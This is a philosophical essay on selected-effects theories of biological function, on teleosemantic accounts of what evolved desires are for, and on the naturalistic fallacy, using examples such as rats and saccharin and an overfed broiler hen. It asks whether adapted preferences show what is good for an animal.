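García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, think that the theory is wrong to base functions on selection. They argue that selection is a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others, and that animals must already be pumping blood and finding food before there is anything to filter. The two propose to define function by the work an organism does to resist the constant tendency towards disorder. They also repeat an older objection, that William Harvey discovered the function of the heart two centuries before Darwin, without any idea of natural selection.

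The objection about Harvey is weak. People could recognise water long before they knew it was H₂O, and Garson presents the selected-effects theory as the same kind of definition as "water is H₂O". García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that useful work comes before selection, but a defender of the theory can agree. The first hearts pumped usefully, and pumping became the function of hearts once it had helped them spread.

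That answer means that a brand-new trait has no function of its own, however useful it is. Dong and Piccinini find this implausible. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, they think digesting it is a function straight away. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi reply in *Selection is Inescapable*, on the Brains Blog, that nearly all new traits are modifications of old ones and inherit the old function, and that any extra benefit is luck until selection favours it. The two views differ on the first hummingbird ancestor whose amino acid receptor also responded to sugar. For Dong and Piccinini, detecting sugar could be a function of the receptor as soon as it regularly helped the bird to feed. For their critics, the receptor's function was still to detect amino acids, and its response to sugar was a lucky side effect.

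Hundertmark and colleagues also question the requirement of regularity. In a severe pneumonia pandemic, most lungs might stop supplying the blood with enough oxygen. If a function has to be a regular contribution, supplying oxygen would then no longer be the lungs' function, and the failing lungs would not count as malfunctioning. How often an effect occurs also doesn't settle whether it is a function. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, although at most one in 300 million does so, and the sound of the heart often helps doctors but is not one of the heart's functions.

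Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, answer that we should look at the occasions when a trait does help and ask how. Sperm that contribute to reproduction nearly always do so by fertilising eggs. Lungs that help do so by supplying oxygen, even when most lungs are sick. To separate functions from lucky accidents, Dong and Piccinini suggest that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. On their view, an effect's being a function can explain why selection favours it, whereas on the selected-effects theory past selection makes the effect a function.

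Hundertmark responded in the comments with a dilemma. If releasing eggs can be a function of wombs even when no womb does it, then it is one, since it would help animals reproduce. If some members of the kind must perform the function, the problem about pandemics returns. This is a strong objection, and Dong and Piccinini would need a more exact definition to meet it. They accept, however, that another legitimate notion of function requires past selection. An argument that begins with why a preference evolved needs that notion, whatever the best account of "function" in physiology turns out to be.

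### What kind of "supposed to" is this?

In *Norms from Nature*, Burelli (2019) argues that functions are real standards in nature. A good eye is one that sees well, and this would be true even if nobody were there to say so. The standard is also independent of morality, so Hitler's heart was a good heart if it pumped well. Neander similarly held that giving something a function gives it a standard it could fail to meet, even every time. Garson makes the weaker claim that functions are "normative" only in the sense that a trait can malfunction, without implying anything about values or what anyone ought to do.

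For Davies, nature contains no such standards. As Brandon explains the view, a history of selection consists of some ancestors leaving more descendants than others, and nothing in that history determines what a trait is supposed to do. People have seen many hearts pump, so they expect the next one to pump, and they mistake this expectation for a natural standard that the heart must meet. The view has some force, because it is hard to say what a past difference in reproduction could require of anything. But expectation doesn't seem to fully explain our judgments of malfunction. If pneumonia had damaged nearly everyone's lungs, we would stop expecting the next pair to work well but would still think they were faulty. Davies can reply that our expectations also draw on what we know about how lungs work, but then those expectations begin to look like knowledge of a standard.

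Even if Burelli's view is right, the standard gives no one a reason to do anything. Burelli says that people have reasons to fix a bad heart because they care about surviving. The reasons can change while the function stays the same. Burelli imagines a polar bear that dies of heat stroke at the equator. Its fur's function is to keep heat in, and it does this very well. Anyone who wants to save the bear has a reason to stop the fur from keeping heat in, and the fact that the fur meets its standard is no reason to leave it alone.

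Functions can also conflict. The function of a zebra's stripes may be to keep tsetse flies away, while the function of the fly's mouthparts is to pierce skin, and the function of the coat of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness is to hide it from the immune system. If a function alone gave people a reason to see it fulfilled, they would have a reason to help all three.

Even in medicine, a malfunction alone may not make a condition something to treat. *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder* examines Jerome Wakefield's account, on which a disorder must involve a dysfunction that is typically harmful by a society's values. In *A Domino Theory of Disease*, Fagerberg (2024) agrees that some dysfunctions are clearly not diseases, but looks for a biological way to tell which ones are, without Wakefield's appeal to values.

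Burelli thinks that a functional standard can sometimes take priority over a moral one. A good soldier fights well, and a state may need good soldiers to survive even if a morally good person would refuse to fight. An assassin can also be good by a functional standard, but Burelli concludes that there should be no assassins. The difference lies in what people need soldiers for. Okasha finds the selected-effects theory attractive partly because it identifies what traits are for without mentioning what is good for the organism. This leaves open whether the ends that selection favoured are also the rat's own interests.

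## Teleosemantics and what an animal's desire is for

The ends that selection favoured might become the rat's own ends through its desires. If the rat's liking for sweetness has the function of getting it sugar, and a desire's function settles what the desire is for, then the rat wants sugar. This is the fourth step of the argument from evolution to duty, and teleosemantics is the theory behind it.

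### How a mental state can miss its object

It is hard to see what makes the firing of nerve cells *about* anything. The simplest suggestion is that a mental state represents whatever causes it, but then no state could be wrong, and a state that cannot be wrong arguably does not represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If small foxes can cause her belief, then on this suggestion the belief means that a cat or a small fox is present, so Joan is right.

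Desires have the same problem. If a desire were for whatever it leads the animal to, no animal could ever fail to get what it wanted. The rat's liking leads it to sugar in a barn and to saccharin in a laboratory, so the rat would want sugar-or-saccharin, and the jewel beetle would want females-or-bottles.

A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Likewise, if a belief's function determines what it represents, the belief can be false, and if a desire's function determines what it is for, the desire can go unfulfilled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, this literature has focused mostly on belief-like states. Desires have had much less attention, although the argument about the rat depends on them.

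### Papineau's rule and two rivals

Papineau's version starts with desires. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, he holds that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect the desire has the biological purpose of producing. He means that some past selection process favoured the desire, or the ability to form desires of that type, because it produced that effect. Like Garson, he counts learning as a selection process.

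Papineau explains beliefs after desires, because beliefs have no particular results of their own. The belief that there is ice-cream in the fridge leads one person to the fridge and keeps a dieter out of the kitchen. A belief's purpose is to help satisfy whatever desires are active, so it is true under the conditions in which the actions it prompts would satisfy them. The principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy desires cannot explain both kinds of state on its own, and Papineau compares trying to make it do so to solving one equation with two unknowns. If we reinterpreted all of someone's beliefs and desires about sugar as being about salt, the principle would hold just as well. He therefore uses biological purpose to settle what desires are for.

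Other philosophers have tried to explain what a desire is for without appealing to evolution. On the extinction theory, which Bertrand Russell proposed in 1921 and J. T. Whyte later developed, a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and that someone who cannot reach some grapes may stop wanting them. On the reinforcement theory, which Papineau attributes to Fred Dretske, a desire is for the result that makes the animal more likely to repeat its behaviour when the desire next arises. His counterexample is that going to the corner shop has often got him chocolate, but he has never come to want trips to the shop for their own sake.

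The shop example is a weaker objection to the reinforcement theory for rats than for people. Papineau explains that humans can choose a means by working out what it leads to, so they don't need to grow fond of it. He regards reinforcement as a more primitive way of producing behaviour, and an animal that depends more on it may fit the reinforcement theory better than a person does.

However, it is unclear under either rival theory whether saccharin is what rats want. Rats learned a response to get it, so by the reinforcement theory it was at least part of what they wanted. But Beeler and colleagues found that taste without nutrition was a much weaker reward for work than sucrose, so the answer depends on the test. To apply the extinction theory, we would need to know why a rat eventually stops drinking, and it may only be full. The beetle case is a little clearer. The males stayed on the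 beer bottles until someone pulled them off, so the bottles did not make the desire go away.

### Who uses the signal

Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. The two may be separate animals or parts of one animal. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped beavers in the past only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. In Millikan's terms, danger is a Normal condition for the consumers to perform their function.

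As with the rabbit's escape behaviour, this condition does not have to be common. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the example of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. He supposes that most of these calls are false alarms, set off by clouds or aeroplanes. A wasted glance does the monkey little harm and an unnoticed eagle may kill it, so selection could favour a call that was nearly always false. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped only when there was an eagle.

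The same reasoning applies to the signal from a rat's tongue. The systems that control drinking use it, and sweet drinks gave the rat's ancestors energy only when they contained sugar. So the signal means something like "sugar here", and it is false when the rat drinks saccharin. The pancreas may use the signal too, if Valenstein and Weber guessed correctly about insulin.

Some signals describe and command at once. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call means both that there is food here and that the chicks should come and eat it. It has the first meaning because the chicks' response helps only if there is food, and the second because its function is to bring them to the food. A chick responds without inferring what to do from separate beliefs and desires. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu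 Representations*, argues that the standard version of teleosemantics makes every representation two-sided in this way, a result he considers far too broad. Even so, the distinction between describing and commanding is useful for preferences, because the rat's liking might be a command to drink, a report about the drink, or both.

### Fly, food or black dot

In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that functions cannot give mental states definite contents. A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark, moving thing. The signal in its brain that triggers the snap might mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Fodor asks us to suppose that the small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings are all flies, and that they include every fly there. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it seems arbitrary to say that selection favoured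 detecting one rather than the other.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan thinks it means "frog food", because snapping benefited frogs by getting them food. Neander thinks it means "small, dark, moving thing", because frogs' eyes do not respond to nourishment as such, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. On her view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that attacks the experimenter's hand does. Manolo Martínez argues for "fly", because being a fly explains why smallness, darkness and nourishment occur together so often. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving the content indefinite.

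In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga separates two sources of the problem. Many events lead to the signal, such as the fly's passing and the pattern of light on the eye. Each event also has many properties, since the same insect is a fly, nutritious, small and not poisonous. Artiga thinks that Millikan's focus on the consumer rules out the pattern of light, because light on the retina does not feed the animal, but that it cannot determine which of the insect's properties the signal represents.

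A further problem is that a desire has a long series of effects, so it is unclear which one the desire is for. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau describes a "concertina" of functions. Catching a fly fills the frog's stomach, which puts nutrients in its blood, which helps it to have offspring, and selection favoured the whole series. To pick out one effect, he uses Neander's idea that a part's specific function is the one whose failure shows that the part itself is malfunctioning. If a person's muscles get no oxygen, the problem may be in the heart, but if the blood in the lungs takes up no oxygen, something is wrong with the lungs themselves, so their specific function is to oxygenate the blood. Similarly, the specific function of the desire for sex is to lead to sex, since a failure to conceive may be due to the reproductive organs.

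This fix works best for animals that bring their information and desires together in one system. Frogs don't seem to do this. Separate visual channels guide how they snap at prey, avoid obstacles, and jump away from looming threats, and brain damage can disrupt one of these abilities while sparing the others. Papineau therefore suspects that the frog's signal has no single meaning, and that it means "fly" to the system that catches prey and "source of nutrients" to the system that digests it.

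### What the rat and the beetle want

The rat's drinking leads to a sweet taste, then to sugar in the gut if the drink contains any, then to energy, and perhaps eventually to offspring. Neander's idea rules out energy and offspring as what the rat wants, because if a rat drinks sugar water and cannot digest it, its gut is faulty but its liking for sweetness is working properly.

The choice between sweetness and sugar is harder. For the rat's ancestors, tasting something sweet and taking in sugar were usually the same event, so asking which effect came first does not help. Papineau says that thirst has done its job when water gets into the body, which suggests that the rat's liking has done its job when sugar does. Yet the liking isn't malfunctioning when a rat drinks saccharin, so by that test sweetness seems to be the better candidate. The test isn't reliable, though, because the liking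 isn't malfunctioning when a rat has nothing sweet to drink either.

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* might seem to settle the matter in favour of sugar. Sweet water without sugar would not have fed the rat's ancestors, so it was sugar that made the difference. But the liking spread because it responded to sweetness *and* brought in sugar, and selection was for both parts of that causal role. Artiga also rejects the idea that this distinction solves the problem. (Fodor's complaint sometimes takes a more extreme form, that selection cannot tell "sugar" from "sugar or saccharin". Sterelny's reply is that artificial categories like these are a general problem for philosophy. This seems right, since one could as easily ask why chemists study sugar rather than sugar-or-flying-pigs.)

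The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a colour-blind species, the kimu, in which a mutation makes some members enter a certain brain state whenever they see red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu want a place with fewer snorf, even if they have never met one. Pietroski says that they want to see red, and that they would eagerly go to a red flag planted among the snorf. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill, but wanting to see something red seems a good enough reason.

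The saccharin bottle is a real version of the red flag, and the rats went to it. That supports the view that their desire is for sweetness. But sweetness without calories is a weaker reward when rats have to work for it, so different parts of the rat's brain may be directed at different things.

The table applies the theories to both animals. Its last row extends Neander's account, which is about perception, to desire.

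| Theory | What the rat wants, and whether saccharin provides it | What the beetle wants, and whether a bottle provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Whatever ends the desire. Unclear. | Whatever ends the desire. No, since the males stayed on. |
| Reinforcement | Whatever strengthens the behaviour. Yes, but less than sucrose does. | Unknown without a test of whether males return to bottles. |
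| Papineau's rule, with Neander's idea | Sweetness (yes) or sugar (no). | Something large, brown and shiny (yes) or a female (no). |
| Millikan's consumers | Sugar. No. | A female. No. |
| Visible or tasted features | Something sweet. Yes. | Something large, brown and shiny. Yes. |

If the beetle's courtship uses a separate channel, as the frog's prey-catching does, there may be no single answer to what he wants.

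The content assigned to a desire could also be too narrow. A sugary fruit full of poison did the rat's ancestors no good, so perhaps the rat wants only unpoisoned sugar. Critics have raised the same problem for Millikan's account of the frog, using the examples of an infected fly and a fly with a crow standing next to it. She replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so their signals cannot have the function of corresponding to such facts. This reply works fairly well for the rat, because in the wild sweetness carried information about sugar but much less about poison.

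### Desires without a history

Papineau's rule seems to leave out desires that no one has had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. No selection process ever favoured that desire. Papineau could reply that John's desire combines concepts, such as burying and trees, which got their content from simpler beliefs and desires that have a history of selection. No one has worked out this reply in full. The problem is less serious for rats, whose desires are probably closer to what they inherited or learned.

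Donald Davidson imagined a stranger case in 1987, in which a chance collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks, talks and seems to want breakfast. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the selected-effects theory no part of him has a function, and he has no beliefs or desires. Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander answer that this intuition is mistaken, like the belief before modern chemistry that water could be something other than H₂O. Others, such as Nanay and Piccinini, avoid the problem by basing content on functions that depend much less on the past.

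In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau says he changed his mind after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first thought their consciousness would make it wrong. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway, and that humans are protected by their plans and relationships. Without beliefs or desires, Swamppeople would have no plans or relationships. Papineau now holds that teleosemantics is a claim about the actual world, where states with a history of selection play the roles we associate with beliefs and desires. If something else played those roles in a swamp, we would have moral concern for whatever played them. Peter Schulte objects that if Swampman could have desires without a history, then desires cannot fundamentally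 consist in a history of selection.

Whether or not Schulte is right, Papineau's answer weakens any argument from selection to value. He accepts that patients with a brain implant that restored their lost beliefs would not care at all if the implant had formed by accident overnight. By the same reasoning, a swamp rat that sought out sweet drinks and suffered when it was hungry would matter as much as an ordinary rat because of what goes on in it now, even though it had no ancestors.

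### If a preference is a command

Suppose the rat's liking works like the command "get sugar". Teleosemantics explains what would count as carrying out the command, but not whether doing so is good. Most teleosemanticists accept that no "ought" follows from a function alone, and Papineau writes that it has always mystified him why anyone thinks biology helps with normativity.

Papineau's own example of Cuthbert Coward shows that someone can succeed biologically without getting what he wants. Cuthbert would rather avoid every scratch than win a battle. Natural selection might give people like him an unfounded belief that they cannot be hurt, so that they fight and gain the spoils. If Cuthbert fights and is wounded, his desire is unfulfilled, but he may leave more descendants. We can use Papineau's theory to identify the unfulfilled desire, but not to decide whether Cuthbert would have been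 better off at home.

Other commands are plainly bad to carry out. People sometimes want to kill themselves, and a theory that made fulfilling such a desire good would be hard to take seriously. Infected rats' attraction to cats may be an animal example, if it evolved to serve the parasite.

A desire-based theory of welfare would supply the missing premise, that it is good for an animal to get what it wants. But such a theory fits awkwardly with the view that what satisfies an animal's desire depends on its remote ancestors. Suppose experimenters take away a rat's sweet drink and drip sugar into its stomach while it sleeps. If the rat's desire is for sugar, it has what it wants, though it tastes nothing and keeps searching for the bottle. A defender could say that an animal benefits only when it notices that its desire is fulfilled, but then the benefit depends on the rat's experience, and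 saccharin could provide the same experience.

### If a preference is an evaluation

Perhaps the rat's liking is closer to the judgement "this is good". Teleosemantics can then give it a truth condition. Acting on the judgement helped the rat's ancestors when what they consumed promoted their survival and reproduction, so the judgement is true of sugar and false of saccharin. This gives a clear sense in which an evolved preference can be mistaken, even though the animal enjoys the result.

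It is doubtful that "good" means this. On this recipe, people who enjoy sex with contraception are making a false judgement. Degrees of liking are also a problem. In the example from Samuelson and Swinkels, selection favoured a pleasure in eating worth twice the average benefit of eating. So if degrees of liking represent fitness, selection can favour badly inaccurate representations. And if we make the content more specific, as most teleosemanticists would, the judgement becomes "this is sugar", which is not an evaluation.

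Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, addresses the same question for human morality. Sinclair makes the admittedly controversial assumption that the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it helped groups cooperate for mutual benefit. Members of a group might groom one another for ten minutes a day or for two hours, for example, and they gain from settling on some rule. Judging something wrong is a way of negotiating over rules without fighting. The judgement that cloning is wrong is recent, but its function derives from that of the old capacity that produces it.

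On this account, the judgement that an act is wrong is partly a command to stop the act, to disapprove of it, and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. It also represents the act as part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern of behaviour. Moral judgements need this descriptive content because they have to be sensitive to what benefits people. Sinclair imagines a group that settles its sexual morality by adopting whatever Anna thinks, and Anna thinks that all sex is wrong. The group coordinates perfectly, but its members are frustrated and its population plummets, so their judgements have not done what the capacity for moral judgement was selected to do.

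Sinclair then applies a test from G. E. Moore, who asked whether any natural description could mean the same as "good". Someone who understands all the words could, without confusion, accept that murder is part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern but not accept that it is wrong. The description that teleosemantics supplies is therefore not a moral one. Even if wrongness turned out to be disadvantageousness, as water turned out to be H₂O, the two judgements would still differ in meaning. The theory gives only sufficient conditions for having a descriptive content, so Sinclair does not conclude that moral judgements describe nothing moral. But it is hard to see how adding further non-moral descriptions would produce the recommending force that moral judgements have.

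The rat's supposed evaluation fails the same test more easily. A person can agree that sweet things raised the fitness of ancestral rats and still wonder whether there is anything good about a particular rat getting something sweet.

Harms (1999), in *The Evolution of Normative Systems*, is more optimistic about finding moral truths in evolutionary history. Harms starts from the idea that every adapted mechanism has a rule, which we can write as a set of pairs:

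(condition, what the mechanism was selected for doing in that condition).

The rule is broken whenever the condition holds but the mechanism does not perform its function. Such rules have two features that people expect of moral rules. No culture can change them by decree, and animals can break them, unlike laws of physics.

Some mechanisms evolved to enforce the rules of other mechanisms. Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that moral indignation evolved to protect cooperation from cheats. If so, the signal that identifies someone as a cheat is true when that person has broken the cooperative system's rule, just as the vervet's call is true when there is an eagle. "That's wrong" may often put such a signal into words, and Harms thinks that it can then be objectively true. It can also be true in several ways at once, as driving on the wrong side of the road may break separate evolved rules against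 stupidity, endangering people and defying conventions.

The account explains how moral feelings could be accurate or inaccurate, but this kind of accuracy may not matter much. If people had evolved indignation to punish anyone who shares food with outsiders, the judgement that such sharing is wrong would be true in Harms's sense. Harms does not claim that the underlying rules bind anyone. The rules of evolved design are not normative in themselves, and people break them with impunity. On this view, a rule matters to someone because a mechanism in that person enforces it, and there is no further reason to care.

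On this view, if rats' brains evolved to lower the value of sweet things that bring no energy, the signal that lowers it would be true when a rat drinks saccharin, because the rat's liking for sweetness has failed to get it sugar. The signal would represent the preference's failure to perform its function, which may or may not be bad for the rat. Whether it is *wrong* to withhold sugar from a rat would depend on the enforcement mechanisms that evolved in humans, and the function of the rat's preference would be relevant only if one of those mechanisms responded to it.

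## The naturalistic fallacy and the gap between "evolved" and "good"

Anyone who argues that sugar is good for rats because rats evolved to seek it will probably hear that this is the naturalistic fallacy. That label does little to show whether the argument fails, because people use it for different mistakes, and an argument that avoids one may still make another. *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (Curry, 2006) lists eight. Daniel Dennett uses the term for deriving "ought" from "is", Simon Blackburn for identifying an ethical concept with a natural one, and Dylan Evans for arguing that something is good because it is natural.

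### "Is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with claims about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". He said that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer has to explain how it could follow from claims that don't contain it. His point applies to reasoning in general and predates the theory of natural selection by more than a century.

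Curry illustrates the gap with the New York subway. The fact that the number 4 train goes to Grand Central gives you no reason to board it unless you want to get to Grand Central. Similarly, the fact that only sugar will keep a certain rat alive gives a farmer no reason to feed it sugar unless the farmer wants the rat to live, or ought to keep it alive. The rat's evolutionary history would only add more facts of the same kind.

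Hume thought that values come from human feelings, and so are connected to nature. In his example, someone who examines a murder will find motives and actions but no vice until they notice their own disapproval. A biologist could accept this view and still explain how such feelings evolved.

The biologist Edward O. Wilson, who tried to extend evolutionary explanations of animal behaviour to human ethics, did not think the move from "is" to "ought" was a mistake. According to Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, Wilson pointed out that scientists often go from one kind of talk to another, as when they start with molecules bouncing around a chamber and end with temperature and pressure. He saw no reason why we could not likewise start with "humans need the forests" and end with "we ought to preserve the forests".

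The comparison works against Wilson, because physicists need a further claim to get from molecules to temperature. In a simple gas, that claim is that the average energy of a molecule's motion is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Without such a claim, facts about the speed of molecules would imply nothing about temperature. Wilson's argument about forests also needs a connecting claim, that we ought to preserve what humans need. Most people accept that claim, which is probably why they don't notice it is missing.

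### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for a narrower error. In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he compares good with yellow. Physicists can tell us which vibrations of light make us see yellow, but people knew the colour long before they knew about the vibrations, so the vibrations are not what they mean by "yellow". Likewise, all good things may share some other property, such as being pleasant. The fallacy is to think that naming this other property defines "good".

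Moore objected to making claims such as "pleasure is good" true by definition. He allowed that pleasure could be good, or even the only good thing, without "good" meaning "pleasant", just as an orange can be yellow although "orange" does not mean "yellow". One of his reasons was that nobody can argue about a claim that is true by definition. If one person defines a triangle as a circle and another defines it as a straight line, neither can prove the other wrong. The same would be true of two moralists if one defined "good" as "pleasant" and the other defined it as "favoured by selection".

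Moore tested any proposed definition of "good" by asking whether the thing it describes is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be the same as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. But someone who wonders whether pleasure is good is plainly wondering about something else. Philosophers now call such a question open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of this argument in passing, but Moore made it central.

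The broiler hen's enormous appetite is an adaptation that breeders selected. A farmer who knows the whole history of the breed can still sensibly ask whether satisfying that appetite is good, and may well answer no, given what overeating does to the hen's health. If "good" meant "satisfies a preference that is an adaptation", this would be like asking whether satisfying an adaptation is satisfying an adaptation. Moore was writing about goodness in general, but the result is the same if we ask whether satisfying the appetite is good *for the hen*.

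The test shows only that the words differ in meaning. Moore himself allowed that everything we desire to desire might turn out to be good, although "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". The test likewise leaves open whether satisfying an adapted preference is always good. The hen's case suggests that it isn't, but to reach that conclusion we have to look at her health and have some view about what is good for hens.

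### Frankena's objection and the example of water

In 1939 William Frankena objected that Moore's charge begs the question. Someone who says that goodness is pleasantness thinks these are two names for one property. Moore accuses this person of confusing two properties, but whether there are two is what they disagree about. To call the definition a fallacy, Moore must first show that it is wrong. His open question argument was supposed to show this, but it relies on our sense of what we have in mind when we use a word, and a correct definition need not be obvious. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what knowledge is. If one of them has the right definition, many people who understand the word "knowledge" can still doubt it.

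Later philosophers gave a more general reply. Before modern chemistry, someone could fully understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H₂O. The question was open even though water was H₂O. So even if "good" does not mean the same as any description in biology or psychology, goodness might be a natural property that people have to discover by inquiry. Moore would have had difficulty answering this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he either did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property or thought that whatever is true of one is true of the other.

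This reply seems right, so Moore did not refute everyone who identifies goodness with something natural. But it offers little help to someone who wants to identify what is good for an animal with the satisfaction of its adapted preferences. Chemists had evidence for their identity, since samples of water turned out to consist of H₂O and this composition helped to explain how water behaves. What is good for an animal and what satisfies its adapted preferences too easily differ, as they do in the overfed hen and the diabetic rat. People who agree on all the biology can also go on disagreeing about what is good for a hen, in a way that people who know the chemistry don't go on wondering whether water is H₂O. A defender could say that the inquiry into goodness is still at an early stage.

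### Why natural things need not be good

The everyday objection to appeals to nature does not depend on this theory of meaning. Hume distinguished three senses of "natural", and none of them separates virtue from vice. If "natural" means "not miraculous", everything people do is natural, including their crimes. If it means "usual", heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality, since both are rare. If it means "not artificial", good and bad deliberate actions are equally unnatural, because people do both with some design in mind.

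In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore considers health, which seems both natural and obviously good. He argues that a purely natural definition of health can only mean the normal state of an organism. He thinks defining health as whatever evolution preserves amounts to the same thing, because evolution explains why some forms of life are normal. But the genius of Socrates or Shakespeare was not normal, and nobody thinks it was bad for that reason. When people use "healthy" to mean something good, they no longer mean just "normal". Moore compares confusing the two meanings to thinking that an Irish joke must be an animal because both are called "bulls".

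Some people take the natural to be the minimum needed for life, and say that we should live as simply as the beasts do. Moore replies that an act may be necessary for survival without being praiseworthy, and that life may be worth living only because of things we don't need to survive. He quotes an ancient dialogue attributed to Lucian, in which a speaker says that lions do not love, but they don't philosophise either.

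### Moore against Spencer

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer turned the appeal to nature into a system. He thought human ethical conduct is the form that conduct in general takes in the last stages of its evolution. In his view, societies become less warlike and more industrial, and their members learn to pursue their own lives without injuring one another. Spencer concluded that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it moves in this direction. His ideal was a permanently peaceful society, which people don't usually associate with "Social Darwinism", the name later given to such views.

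Moore replied that Spencer had argued that some kinds of conduct are more evolved and had then announced that they are better, without noticing that he had left out the most important step. Darwin's theory could not supply that step. "Survival of the fittest" means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive, not of whatever is fittest for some good purpose. If the earth gradually cooled, the same process might replace us with a species that we think much lower. Evolution in Spencer's sense is also not a law like gravity, but something that happened under certain conditions. Under other conditions, the same natural laws might produce change in the opposite direction.

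Moore admitted that this was not the whole of Spencer's view, and thought the French writer Jean-Marie Guyau a clearer example of the fallacy. Elsewhere Spencer says that life is good only if it brings more pleasant feeling than unpleasant. On that view, the direction of evolution is at most a guide to where pleasure lies. But Spencer also seems to hold that conduct is better if it produces more life, provided that life contains more pleasure than pain. Moore objected that more life does not always mean more pleasure. Suppose one way of living produces 1,000 years of life with one unit of pleasure in each year, while another produces 200 years with ten units in each. The second produces twice as much pleasure, so someone who cares only about pleasure must prefer it. If Spencer still prefers the first, he must value quantity of life for its own sake, and he has given no argument for that.

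The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses Spencer's argument on the more basic ground that Darwinian evolution has no goal and gives no meaning to "more evolved". This objection is correct, but it applies only to Spencer's version. An argument from adaptations doesn't need evolution to have a direction, and it still has the gap Moore pointed out between "evolved" and "good".

### Writing in the missing premise

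Here is the argument about the hen in its simplest form:

1. The hen's appetite is an adaptation.
2. So it is good for the hen to satisfy her appetite.

This is invalid, because the premise could be true and the conclusion false. A bridge premise repairs it:

1. The hen's appetite is an adaptation.
2. It is always good for an animal to satisfy a preference that is an adaptation.
3. So it is good for the hen to satisfy her appetite.

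The new argument is valid, so neither Hume nor Moore would object to its logic. It also avoids Moore's fallacy, as long as its defender offers the second premise as a claim about goodness and not as a definition. But someone who added the premise that satisfying an adapted preference is always *bad* could reach the opposite conclusion just as validly. The argument's soundness therefore depends on whether its bridge premise is true, and that premise is false if the hen's health matters to her welfare.

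We could weaken the premise to the claim that satisfying an adapted preference is usually good for an animal that lives in surroundings like those of its ancestors. This avoids the counterexamples of the overfed hen and the mayfly that lays her eggs on a road. The weaker premise is plausible for thirst, but less so for a preference that leads a parent to wear out its body raising more young. With "usually" in the premise, the conclusion is only probable, so evidence about the particular animal could overturn it.

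Writing out an argument's unstated premise can also show that few people would defend it. Curry recounts Peter Singer's reply to Wilson, who had argued that our genes come from a common pool and will return to it, and concluded that we ought not to endanger the human gene pool. Singer pointed out that the argument needs the premise that we ought not to do anything that threatens the long-term survival of our genes. Wilson had neither stated nor defended this premise, and someone who chooses to have no children may see no reason to believe it.

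Klenk's *Evolutionary Ethics* describes a 1927 ruling in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck without her consent, on the ground that her children would probably be "socially inadequate". Supporters of forced sterilisation often appealed to evolution. According to Klenk, the ruling assumed that people whom others judge unproductive have fewer rights. Facts about heredity could not establish that assumption.

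### Bridges that evolutionary ethicists have offered

Ruse thinks the charge of fallacy did not trouble Wilson and others because they believed that evolution makes progress. If life has moved from worse to better, helping it along seems good. Spencer believed this, and so did the biologist Julian Huxley, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about politics. Spencer wanted the state to leave people alone and opposed laws to relieve the poor. Huxley wanted a state that planned its affairs scientifically, and admired the dams that the American government built in the Tennessee Valley. Since they shared a premise about evolution and still disagreed this much, their politics must have come largely from somewhere else.

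Ruse also doubts that evolution is progressive. By biological standards the virus that causes AIDS is more successful than the gorilla, but nobody thinks it is morally superior. Natural selection can also remove abilities, as it seems to have done with sight in some cave fish. Moore points out that calling the history of life a success on the whole is already a value judgement. Even if that judgement were correct, we would still have to decide which results were improvements. The idea of evolutionary progress also has very little bearing on individual animals, since a rat that gets its sugar does nothing for the progress of life.

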